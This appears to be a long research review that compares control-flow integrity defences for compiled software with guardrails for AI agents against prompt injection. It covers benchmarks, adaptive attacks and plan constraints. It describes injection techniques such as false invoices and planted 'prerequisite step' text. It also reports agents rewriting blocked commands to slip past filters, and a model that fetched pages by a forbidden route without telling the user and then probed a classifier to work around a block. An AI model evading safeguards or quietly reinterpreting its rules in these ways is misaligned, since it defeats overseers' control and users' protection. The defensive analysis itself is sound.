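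They applied the test to a coarse-grained policy stricter than the published ones it was based on. The policy had an AIR of 99.06% and cut the number of gadgets from 128,929 to 1,462. Five of the remaining gadgets, all in the C library, were enough to run arbitrary code.

For the same reason, stopping a known attack is weak evidence of strength. *Lockdown* (2014) points out that an attacker may still be able to exploit the same bug through another path that CFI permits.

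### A fixed list of attacks

Most published results for agent defences measure success against known attacks. *AgentDojo* (2024) presents a benchmark of 629 security cases set in simulated services such as banking, Slack and travel booking. In each case, the agent is working on a user's task when it comes across text that an attacker has planted. The benchmark software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

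Attack success rate is a more direct measure than AIR because it counts harmful actions instead of places a program could go. But the standard attack is a fixed template, a message marked as important that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do something else first. Like AIR, the score measures how much of a known set a defence blocks, while a real attacker needs only one option that the defence doesn't block. The set for AIR at least includes every byte of the program, but nobody can list every misleading email. The *AgentDojo* paper describes its attacks as relatively simple and suggests adding stronger ones.

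A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the standard attack against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and it succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so any defence added to that model would look almost perfect. *AgentDyn* (Li and colleagues) suggests that developers have probably trained many newer models on that attack's template, and it used older models for its main tests partly for that reason. It used the same fixed attack, so the low success rates it found against Progent and DRIFT aren't evidence about adaptive attacks.

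### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to block planted instructions, and others to keep users from obtaining forbidden answers. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. The automated methods generated attack texts, scored the results and used those results to generate better texts. More than 500 people also competed to break defences by hand.

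Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One defence marks untrusted text, and another repeats the user's request after it. On AgentDojo, the standard attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

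Many of the texts that got past the filters didn't look harmful. Attackers often presented their task as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human attackers between them succeeded in every case.

The researchers had plenty of computing power and gave the search each filter's confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. They wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences, not how much effort it would take. They conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Passing the Basic Exploitation Test can't show more than that either.

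The twelve defences were prompts, training methods, filters and techniques for detecting when planted text had changed the model's behaviour. None limited the agent to a plan or policy made in advance, so an attacker who got past a filter and persuaded the model could use any tool the agent had. With Progent, the attacker would still need a harmful call that the policy permits. The 90% figures therefore don't predict how often agents limited to a plan or policy will fail, but they do show that a good score on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of security.

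### One adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues ran their adaptive test of Progent in June 2026, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B both to run the agent and to write the policies. They aimed the attack at the policy-writing model, presenting the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already approved.

| AgentDojo area | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adaptive attack |
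|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one overall. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the request sound routine also made the agent less likely to act on it. If so, the 2.6% partly reflects a weak attack.

The workspace results can't show whether Progent helped, because no attack succeeded there even without it. In the example the researchers examined, the small model read the planted instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. Excluding workspace, the three means are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

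The researchers ran the whole experiment three times and got nearly the same results, so the figures are stable for this attack, but a different attack might still succeed. The test covered only eight user tasks in each area. A more capable model could change the result in either direction, because it might write tighter policies but might also be better at carrying out complicated planted instructions. The share of user tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent, and an agent that gets less done has fewer chances to do harm.

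The result agrees with Shi and colleagues' own adaptive tests of Progent, but both studies focused on the policy-writing model. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try an attack that used only tools the policy already allowed.

### Broader tests of plan constraints

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. Four of the defences, Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict the agent's actions. In their system, AutoDojo, a language model writes a planted text, is given only the number of times the text worked, generates an explanation for the result and tries again. It gets six rounds for each target.

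One of their examples closely resembles the false invoice. A user asks a banking agent to pay a bill in a file, and an attacker wants the money sent to another account. Because the standard attack reads like an instruction, PIGuard removes it. AutoDojo's version looks like an ordinary bill with updated payment details, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays the attacker.

The table gives the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that was easy to attack and therefore shows the differences between defences clearly.

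| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Standard attacks that succeeded | AutoDojo attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The four defences that restrict actions held up much better than the filters. DRIFT's rate more than doubled, which Ma and colleagues link to its use of a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. CaMeL's highest rate on any of the five models was 1.8%, but it completed the fewest tasks on four of them.

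Progent's overall attack success rate hides a change, as AIR can. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded more often than the standard attack in banking (10.4% against 8.3%) and Slack (8.6% against 4.8%), but less often in travel. An attacker who used the better method in each area would have succeeded about 10% of the time, more than either method's average. A real attacker could use the standard attack where it worked better, but AutoDojo had to produce new text.

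The rates for Progent and DRIFT are probably too low for another reason. To save money, the researchers developed the attacks with a cheaper model writing Progent's policies and DRIFT's plans, then tested them with GPT-4o in that role. They call the results a lower bound. AutoDojo's attacker also knew only the general kinds of defence an agent might use, not which one it faced, so it adapted by trial and error rather than by studying the policy.

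AgentDojo has few of the tasks that should be hardest for plan constraints. Only four of the 57 user tasks in this test left the choice of action entirely to outside content, and these gave 24 attack cases. With Progent and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the standard attack succeeded in one of the 24 cases and AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in five. That is too few cases to establish a rate, but the result agrees with *Trident*'s finding that Progent is weaker when instructions come from an email.

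The researchers also ran AutoDojo on *AgentDyn*'s tasks, but left out CaMeL because it would have needed extensive new policies. With Progent defending a GPT-4o-mini agent, 12.7% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded, and the agent completed only 12.0% of its users' tasks under attack. ROPE did much better, completing 43.3% of tasks without an attack, close to the undefended agent's 46.7%, and 2.9% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against it. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also built ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

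*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested another design, CoDA, which enforces a policy fixed before the agent reads the planted text. An attacker who could observe what the agent did and revise the text a limited number of times never succeeded. But when a language model chose the policy, these adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios, more than fixed attacks did. As with CFI, testing whether a policy is enforced doesn't show whether it is a good policy.

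### What a convincing test would need

Narisetty and colleagues propose a more demanding protocol than they were able to run. In it, the attacker knows the policy and optimises the planted text against the actual defence. The attacker also tries to disguise where data came from, persuade a person to approve a harmful action, and leak secrets through side channels. Testers report how many tasks the agent completes and how often it asks for approval, because a defence can stop every attack by blocking everything or by leaving every decision to the user.

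None of these tests of plan-constrained agents does all of that. Narisetty and colleagues knew how Progent worked but tried only one attack template, while Ma and colleagues tried many texts without telling the attacker which defence it faced. Adaptive testing of web agents' defences is also still limited in scope, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). The paper refines attacks separately for each defence and checks whether attacks developed against one agent work on another, since a real attacker may not be able to practise on the target.

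A large number of attacks isn't enough if they are all alike. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment with two automated attack tools, one of which found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each collection, then tried new attacks on both copies. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 cases and the other in 11. The researchers think this happened partly because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. The test was small, but the larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons. Counting attacks this way repeats the mistake of gadget reduction, which counts every gadget as equally useful.

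Testers can also check guardrails outside the model more directly, because these guardrails are supposed to work even when an attacker controls everything the model writes. A tester could take the model's place and request tool calls, without searching for text that would persuade the model to make them. If any permitted sequence of calls achieves the attacker's goal, the policy is too loose for that task. In the invoice example, the tester would find the problem by entering a different account number. If the plan is short, the tester might even be able to check every permitted call, which CFI's evaluators could never do for a large program.

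## Why were weaker versions deployed, and what did they still achieve?

In November 2014, the year three research groups broke coarse-grained CFI, Microsoft released a coarse-grained version for Windows. *On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024) explains how it works. The compiler records every function that the program refers to by address or makes available to other programs. Windows turns these records into a map of valid destinations when it loads the program. Before each indirect call, added code looks up the destination on the map. Any indirect call may go to any function on the map, and Microsoft's version does not check returns.

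This design, called Control Flow Guard, needs only a quick lookup for each call and doesn't require working out which call needs which function. Most CFI that reached ordinary users involved similar compromises for speed and compatibility.

### Getting shadow stacks to work

Several later CFI designs left out the shadow stack to run faster. Software shadow stacks on Intel-compatible processors also have a timing gap in which an attacker can change a return address before the called function copies it.

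*Twenty years later* (Houy and Bartel, 2024) reports that LLVM's developers removed their shadow stack for 64-bit Intel-compatible processors because of this gap. Closing it would have meant changing how programs make calls and returns. Processors save time by predicting where each return will go, and the change would have disrupted those predictions and slowed programs unacceptably. Microsoft also tested a software shadow stack, Return Flow Guard, but found that it had an exploitable race condition and was vulnerable to information leaks.

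LLVM kept its shadow stack for 64-bit Arm processors, which don't have the timing problem. That version protects the stack only by hiding its location, so it isn't designed to resist an attacker who can read the program's memory, even though CFI defenses usually are.

Intel moved shadow-stack checks into the processor with its Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET). A call instruction writes the return address to both the ordinary stack and the shadow stack, and a return instruction compares the two copies. If they differ, the processor raises an exception, as *CVA6-CFI* (2026) describes. Ordinary write instructions can't change the shadow stack, so an attacker who controls the rest of the program's memory still can't forge its entries. Most existing programs can use CET without being recompiled. The exceptions have their own methods for abandoning several unfinished functions at once.

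Arm's pointer authentication stores a short cryptographic code in the unused upper bits of the return address and checks the code before the function returns. This needs no second stack, but Becker and colleagues consider it weaker than Intel's approach. The code usually depends on the current stack position, which different calls can share, so an attacker may be able to substitute a genuine return address from another call.

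### One marker for every target

Both companies chose a much looser check for indirect calls and jumps. Intel's Indirect Branch Tracking (IBT) requires each one to land on a marker instruction. Arm's Branch Target Identification is similar, but its markers can specify whether they accept calls, jumps or both.

A marker shows that some indirect transfer may land there, but not which one. If *M* is the set of marked locations and *Tⱼ* is the set of destinations permitted for transfer *j*, then under IBT

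*Tⱼ* = *M* for every *j*

In the sort2 program, sort's comparison call could therefore reach lt, gt or any other marked function, including one that deletes files. The hardware stops an attacker from jumping into the middle of a function, which rules out many gadgets. But a large program has many marked functions, and the attacker can still reach all of them.

Software can narrow the choice. FineIBT, an addition to IBT in the Linux kernel, gives each function a number derived from the types of its arguments and result. The caller puts the number it expects in a register, and the called function compares it with its own. The permitted set becomes

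*Tⱼ* = {*f* in *M* : type(*f*) = type(*j*)}

This would exclude the file-deleting function unless it had the same type as lt and gt. LLVM's CFI uses the same principle without a hardware marker.

| Defence | Main use | What an indirect call may reach |
|---|---|---|
| Control Flow Guard | Windows | Any function on the program's map |
| LLVM CFI | Android | Functions of the expected type |
| IBT | Recent Intel processors | Any marked location |
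| FineIBT | Linux kernel | Marked functions of the expected type |

None of these four protects returns, so a defender has to add a shadow stack or pointer authentication.

### Compatibility came first

*ConFIRM* (Xu, Ghaffarinia and colleagues, 2019) tested how well CFI worked with real software. It identified 20 features that are common in commercial programs and difficult for CFI to handle. One is the callback, in which a program gives the operating system a pointer to a function to call later. CFI can't easily check that call, because it happens in code the program's developers don't control.

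The researchers wrote a small program for each feature and ran it under 12 CFI implementations. They checked whether the program still worked and whether CFI blocked a malicious version of the same behaviour. About 47% of the combinations of program and implementation failed one test or the other. The table shows some of the results.

| Implementation | Programs that still worked | Programs that worked and were protected |
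|---|---|---|
| LLVM on Linux, with its shadow stack | 100% | 67% |
| Microsoft's compiler | 100% | 59% |
| GCC's check on C++ virtual calls | 100% | 33% |
| OFI, a research system for Windows | 83% | 71% |
| PathArmor, a research system for Linux | 84% | 32% |

The defences built into major compilers broke none of the test programs. OFI protected the largest share but broke one test in six, which would be a serious obstacle for a company with millions of customers. Xu and colleagues also found that CFI in the three main compilers left return addresses unprotected, partly because some functions read their return address as if it were an argument.

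One attack bypassed all 12 implementations within seconds. Programs often run several threads, or sequences of work, in the same memory, and the attack used one thread to overwrite another's return address. CET wasn't yet available to test, but it should close this gap because its return instruction does the comparison itself, leaving no time to change the address between check and use.

Compatibility is still a problem, but some of the repair work is now automatic. *CFIghter* (Houy, Kreyssig and Bartel, 2025) describes a tool that builds a program with LLVM's CFI, runs the program's own tests and adds an exception wherever CFI stops legitimate behaviour. On util-linux, a large collection of system tools, the tool repaired 95.8% of the false alarms and kept strict checks at over 89% of indirect calls. The remaining calls have looser checks or none. A legitimate call that the tests never exercise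 could still crash the program.

### Gaps in coverage

A check protects little if an attacker can go around it. Becker and colleagues analysed more than 77,000 files from 33 Android system images. In recent phone images, except the Xiaomi 13's, LLVM's CFI covered at most 17% of programs or libraries. Every protected program also loaded at least one unprotected library.

Android lets protected programs call unprotected libraries so that old and new code can work together. LLVM has no list of valid targets for these libraries, so it allows any indirect call into them, including unintended ones. The standard C library was unprotected on every image. Becker and colleagues conclude that the security benefit is close to nothing until coverage is complete.

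Coverage was much better in the Windows 11 preview build the researchers examined, where only 2.6% of files had no protection. About 86% used eXtended Flow Guard, a stricter successor to Control Flow Guard that matches functions by type. But if the types don't match, the new check falls back on Control Flow Guard's map, so any call can still reach functions that lack type information. They also found that the new check allowed calls to some functions that Microsoft had removed from the old map as unsafe.

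Houy and Bartel reported CFI in fewer than 1% of the Ubuntu and Debian files they studied, compared with about 30% on Android 13. A critical review, *Paper Notes* (2025), objects that their tool recognises only one compiler's CFI on 64-bit Arm. The Linux figure may therefore exclude other forms of protection. Becker and colleagues found that four major Linux distributions built their programs to support CET by default, although their kernels didn't yet support it in September 2023.

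A gap in FineIBT became public in 2025. *A hole in FineIBT protection* (Corbet, 2025) explains that FineIBT checks a call's type inside the called function, so a marked function without the check accepts every call. The kernel had such a function where ordinary programs enter it, and an attacker who could redirect a call there could take over the kernel. Developers added an option to check the type before the call, which is somewhat slower. Patchew's *x86/fred* (2025) records that in August 2025 they also removed the markers from a newer set of entry points.

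Other gaps come from compatibility. According to a vulnerability notice from Rapid7, part of the standard library for Rust, a safer language than C, made a call that FineIBT would stop. Kernel developers therefore left FineIBT off by default in kernels with Rust support, then relaxed this for newer versions of Rust. The kernel also lacks a hardware shadow stack for its own code. Andrew Cooper wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list in February 2025 that Linux can't use one because of how it handles certain interrupts.

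### What the weaker versions stopped

The strongest evidence for the defenders also comes from the Linux kernel. Miller, Ghandat and colleagues (*System Register Hijacking*, 2025) found the entry-point gap, but they report that FineIBT blocked every previously known technique for hijacking the kernel's control flow. They believe their technique was the first to get past it. Their repair restores the protection and slows the system by just under 1%. Corbet reports that it is unclear whether any attacker ever used the gap.

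A defence with fairly low overhead forced attackers to find a new technique, and developers could repair the defence once researchers had found one. Data-only attacks remain possible. FineIBT also needs a processor with IBT, but the Linux kernel mailing list's *x86/kcfi*, a kernel change note, describes older machines as still widely used.

Evidence from ordinary programs is more mixed. In their 2025 guide to LLVM's CFI, Houy and colleagues chose four known bugs, each from a different common class of memory corruption. They rebuilt each affected program with each of LLVM's seven kinds of check and ran a published attack or demonstration.

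| Program | Kind of bug | Did CFI stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| sudo, which runs commands as administrator | Heap buffer overflow | Yes |
| eSpeak NG, a speech synthesiser | Stack buffer overflow | Yes |
| Bento4, a set of video tools | Use of freed memory | No |
| libxmljs, an XML library | Confusion between data types | No |

The check on indirect calls was responsible for both successes. In sudo, the overflow changed a function pointer, and CFI stopped the program when it tried to use that pointer. The Bento4 demonstration only crashed the program and never changed a code pointer, so CFI did not detect it. In libxmljs, the program misread one kind of object as another without performing the type conversion that LLVM checks.

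Four bugs are too few to establish a success rate, and the researchers acknowledge that someone might write a new attack on sudo or eSpeak NG that gets past CFI. Still, CFI would have stopped an attacker who relied on the published attacks against those two programs. None of the four projects supported CFI by default.

Type matching can also leave an attacker very little choice of targets. On the Android images, most groups of interchangeable targets contained a single function, although a few were much larger. Becker and colleagues argue that CFI makes some bugs impossible to exploit and that others require a new technique for each program. They didn't measure attackers' effort, so this is a reasonable argument rather than a finding. The case for hardware shadow stacks is clearer because ordinary ROP depends on forged return addresses, which the processor now rejects.

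### What agent defences cost

Agent defences also have drawbacks. Narisetty and colleagues compare several published systems, including RTBAS and FORGE. RTBAS tracks labels on data but uses a language model for some of its decisions. FORGE is a reference monitor that checks actions against logical rules.

| Defence | Reported cost | Change to an existing agent |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 77% of tasks completed under attack, against 84% undefended; 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens | Rewrite the agent |
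| FIDES | No single headline figure | Adopt its planner |
| Progent | About 15 times as many model calls per task in one test | None in proxy mode |
| RTBAS | About 2% loss of usefulness | Partial |
| FORGE | Not reported | None |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. CaMeL's seven-point loss is for AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3, an older model. CaMeL completed no tasks on *AgentDyn*, which used a different model and tasks that require planning along the way. Xu and colleagues noticed a similar problem with CFI, whose designers mostly measured speed on standard benchmark programs. Slowdowns on those programs had an average correlation of only 0.36 with slowdowns on the features that CFI affects most. Any single measurement of how much a defence hurts performance depends heavily on what the testers asked the program or agent to do.

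Narisetty and colleagues measured Progent's figure in their own experiment with a small model. The extra calls occur because Progent uses a language model to write the rules and review them after tool calls. Most of the overhead of a precise policy comes from deciding which rules it should contain.

The losses in that experiment also varied by area. Under the standard attack, the completion rate with Progent stayed at 31.9% for banking tasks, but fell from 47.5% to 20.8% for Slack tasks and from 56.3% to 28.5% for workspace tasks. No workspace attack had succeeded even without Progent, so in that area it roughly halved the completion rate without measurably improving security.

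Progent's proxy and FORGE can be added to an agent without changing its internals, which gives them a large practical advantage over CaMeL. But Progent's proxy receives only the name and arguments of each tool call. It has no record of where an argument such as an account number came from, so it can't apply a rule that distinguishes the user's number from a stranger's. CFI for compiled software had the same trade-off, because the versions that needed no source code also had the least information about the program.

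### Approval prompts

CaMeL and RTBAS prompt the user to approve doubtful actions. This can lead to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them.

Some researchers' tests use automatic approval, which has the same effect as a user who has stopped reading, so those tests show the harm fatigue could do. The gap between careful review and automatic approval was small for Progent on AgentDojo, where most requests already stated what the user wanted. It was much larger in *Trident*'s tests on tasks like "do what Jane's email says".

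Real users will fall somewhere between these extremes, perhaps depending on how often the agent asks. A defence that asks about every email may therefore be less secure than one that asks only about payments to new accounts. This is only an expectation, because neither test measured how people's attention changes over weeks of use.

### Are agent policies loosening in the same way?

CFI's compatibility rules often allow calls that the defence has no information about. Android permits calls into unprotected libraries, and eXtended Flow Guard falls back on the old map for functions without type information. Narisetty and colleagues report the same kind of default in the deployed form of FIDES, which treats unlabelled data as trusted. This default can keep an agent working when its labels are incomplete, but an attacker's text can also be treated as trusted if it comes from an unlabelled source.

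Earlier sections described three more examples of weaker versions: the tested FIDES policy, which was looser than its designers' basic rule, the automatic approvals in Progent's evaluation, and the network command that Claude Code ran without asking. Of the three systems, only Claude Code is a product in everyday use, and its developers may have exempted the command for reasons other than sparing users another prompt.

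These cases show that agent defences already contain loose defaults and exceptions. They don't show that commercial pressure is loosening the defences over time, as it did when CFI designers merged labels. Such loosening is still plausible, because strict defences have real drawbacks and the systems that are easiest to add often have the least information about the data.

It is also harder to tell what vendors have adopted. Researchers could count protected files on a phone, but a company can change an agent's rules on its own servers without outsiders seeing them. Narisetty and colleagues consider the problem of adding a monitor to an existing agent solved "at least in prototype", but that is little evidence of what products do. The loop OpenAI describes for Codex doesn't fix a plan in advance. Caps like the one in OpenAI's refund example can reduce the damage from a false invoice, but they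 don't check where the account number came from.

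## Where does the comparison with software fail?

An outsider's data can redirect both a C program and an AI agent, but the two differ in ways that affect how well a defender can contain the damage. Some differences help the agent's defender. Others come from features of agents that have no counterpart in software, and most of those help the attacker.

### A plan the attacker can't overwrite

CFI's checks run inside the program whose data memory the attacker controls. Hu and colleagues showed that an attacker could make the checks writable.

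A fixed plan can sit in a separate program, or even on a separate computer, where the text of an email can't change its steps unless the software that runs the plan has a bug. CFI's checks run too often to be moved that far away. The published attacks on fixed plans are consistent with this advantage. Attackers supplied false values, or got their text to a planner before it wrote the plan, but they didn't rewrite a plan that was already running.

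The advantage disappears if the agent can change its own guardrail. In a talk reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security said that in some attacks the agent's own output had redefined the boundaries of its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in. This is analogous to overwriting CFI's checks. A defender can prevent it by keeping the guardrail's settings where none of the agent's tools can write.

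### One checkpoint, several routes

An agent's tool calls all pass through the software around the model, so a defender can check them in one place. The calls also have named arguments, such as "recipient" and "amount", which give a guardrail far more information than the target address of a jump in a program.

But checking every call doesn't guarantee control over every effect. Anthropic describes a case in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document reporting its tests of the model. During internal use, a near-final version of the model couldn't open a website with its web-reading tool. Only a sentence in its prompt prohibited it from fetching pages from the command line instead, and it did so anyway without telling the user. A guardrail that limited network connections, as CompGuard does, would have covered both the tool and the command line.

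Fogel also warned that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list.

Named arguments help less when an agent works through a graphical interface. A click's arguments are screen coordinates, and a guardrail can't determine from those alone whether the click will open a message or send money. Models also seem to be most vulnerable in this setting. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which the attacker had up to fifteen attempts. Attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent used a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with ordinary tools. These figures measure the model's resistance rather than a guardrail's, but they suggest that guardrails are most needed in graphical interfaces, where they have the least information about what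 an action will do.

### An agent can look for a way round

When CFI blocks a transfer, the program stops, but a blocked agent often tries something else, even if nobody is attacking it.

In another case from the Opus 5 card, an automated classifier wrongly blocked a code change by an earlier version of the model. The model decided to run the classifier on its own machine and feed it parts of the change to find what had triggered the block and work around it. Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the activity it monitored. That is rare, but an agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and companies run many agents.

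This can make a small gap in a policy more useful to an attacker. To exploit a gap in a control-flow graph, an attacker has to find it and work out how to use it, but an attacker who misleads an agent may only have to supply the goal and let the agent search for a gap. Shah and Kathrotia's agents rewrote blocked commands until a filter let them through. Ending the request after a violation, as SPA does when it rejects a plan, gives the model fewer chances to search, but it also ends many legitimate tasks that could have recovered.

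The website case also shows that a rule in plain language is open to interpretation, unlike a CFI label, which is a number that the check compares with another number. The model's reasoning first described the rule as unambiguous, then rejected a strict reading as absurd because it would put many pages out of reach. The model settled on a narrower reading that allowed what it was trying to do.

The user's request can be just as ambiguous. "Deal with this invoice" might mean pay it, file it or query it. If a model bases the policy on the wrong meaning, ordinary code will enforce that policy exactly as written.

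### Why SQL could be repaired

SQL, the language of database queries, has a formal grammar. With a parameterised query, a developer gives the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer named ___". The database parses the command before it receives the user's text. It then treats that text as a name, even if it looks like a command to delete every customer.

English grammar doesn't mark whether an order comes from someone entitled to give it. "Send the report to Dana" has the same structure in a user's request and in a stranger's email. Narisetty and colleagues identify this as the reason the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection.

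Zverev and colleagues devised a test of how well models separate instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into a model's architecture, describes the test. It uses 9,160 pairs, each an instruction and some data to apply it to. The tester adds an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to either the instruction or the data and compares the model's outputs. For example, the task might be to summarise a paragraph about whales, and the probe to name the capital of France.

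To score well, a model must answer the probe when it appears in the instruction part and ignore it when it appears in the data part, so a model that always answers or always ignores the probe does badly. Narisetty and colleagues report that Zverev and colleagues found no usable separation between instructions and data in the models they tested, and that neither prompting nor extra training reliably produced one.

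Some researchers have tried to train a model to behave as if it had a parser. StruQ, short for "structured queries", trains a model to follow instructions only in a marked part of the prompt. SecAlign trains it to prefer the user's instruction to a planted one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for both methods. Narisetty and colleagues cite adaptive attacks by Jia and colleagues that succeeded against StruQ almost 100% of the time on one benchmark and 80% to 100% on another. Against SecAlign, the rates were 88% and 46%.

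### Cures at the root

Software developers can also remove the cause of memory corruption by using a memory-safe language such as Rust. Programs in these languages normally can't read or write past the end of a buffer, so an overflow can't change a return address or an administrator flag.

CHERI, a processor design from SRI International and the University of Cambridge, brings similar protection to C and C++. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just an address. CHERI also stores the pointer's bounds and permissions, along with a hidden tag that marks the pointer as valid. If a program tampers with the pointer, the processor clears the tag and the pointer can no longer be used to access memory. An attacker can still send an oversized input, but the processor stops the write at the end of the buffer.

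Cambridge researchers who adapted six million lines of C and C++ to CHERI had to change only 0.026% of them, or roughly 1,600 lines. Microsoft estimated that CHERI could have mitigated over 70% of the memory-safety problems it found in 2019. Adoption has still been slow, because software companies didn't want to adapt their programs before the processors existed, and chip makers didn't want to build the processors without customers. Programs also have to be recompiled to benefit from a CHERI processor.

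| Cure | What enforces it | What an attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Compiler and run-time checks | Mistakes in the program's logic, or parts written in unsafe code |
| CHERI | Processor | Mistakes in the program's logic, or programs nobody has recompiled |
| Parameterised query | Database's parser | False values |
| Training a model to separate instructions from data | The model's learned behaviour | New wording, or false values |

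The first three cures rely on a rule that gives the same answer however the attacker words the input, while a trained model only tends to do so. CHERI's tag also stays with a pointer wherever the program moves it, but a model's output has no tag showing which parts of the prompt produced each word.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop the false invoice, just as a parameterised query will still store a false account number. In this respect agents are harder to protect than C programs, where memory safety also stops most data-only attacks.

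Another approach is to limit which capabilities an agent has at the same time. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of these in any session without human approval. Fogel called such rules helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two. For instance, a false invoice can cost the user money without the attacker learning any secrets.

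### What training had achieved by late 2026

Developers now train models against much stronger attacks than the early researchers used. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned through self-play to attack other models. The company uses it to find weaknesses and make its models more robust.

The best models now do very well on collections of known attacks. For the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan tested the model on 1,804 attacks that people had written in public competitions and that had worked across several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports an October figure from OpenAI, which implies that just under 3% of planted-text attacks worked against GPT-6 Sol. The two companies used different tests, so these figures don't show which model is safer.

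The results depend heavily on the attacker. Three results for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning on come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool. In each test, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 card | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| September 2026 card, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
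| September 2026 card, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

In September, Anthropic's safeguards sent 57% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was easier to attack. That explains part of the first increase but not the last row, because Anthropic says some of the attacks in that row succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer, on more varied attacks, and on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Few real attackers could practise like that, and Anthropic calls the test highly permissive. But the contrast repeats what Nasr and colleagues found with adaptive attacks in 2025.

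Fable 5.1 may be a real improvement. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against the whole system, but only through requests that the safeguards had passed to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a classifier routed the requests and may have sent the most dangerous ones elsewhere.

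Resistance to prompt injection can also get worse from one model to the next. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7, although its other safeguards made up the difference. Simula reports that outside researchers found similar declines in Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Developers have to test each new model's resistance again, whereas they don't need to retest a parameterised query each time the database gets faster.

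Outside testers also keep finding new attacks. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A CFI check that blocks a control transfer once will block the same transfer every time, whereas an attacker has reason to retry against a model that resists 99% of attacks, because a later attempt may succeed.

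Narisetty and colleagues cite attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% after one, ten and a hundred attempts. They describe these as results for coding tasks, but the figures appear to come from a different test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. In its card for the model, Anthropic describes that benchmark as a test of tool use, and one version also includes direct attacks by the user. For coding with extended reasoning, Anthropic reports much lower rates of 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200.

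Suppose every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close to the reported 33.6%. For a hundred attempts it gives 99%, far above the reported 63.0%.

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If *pᵢ* is the chance of success per attempt in scenario *i*, and there are *N* scenarios, the average success rate after *k* attempts is

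*S*(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*]

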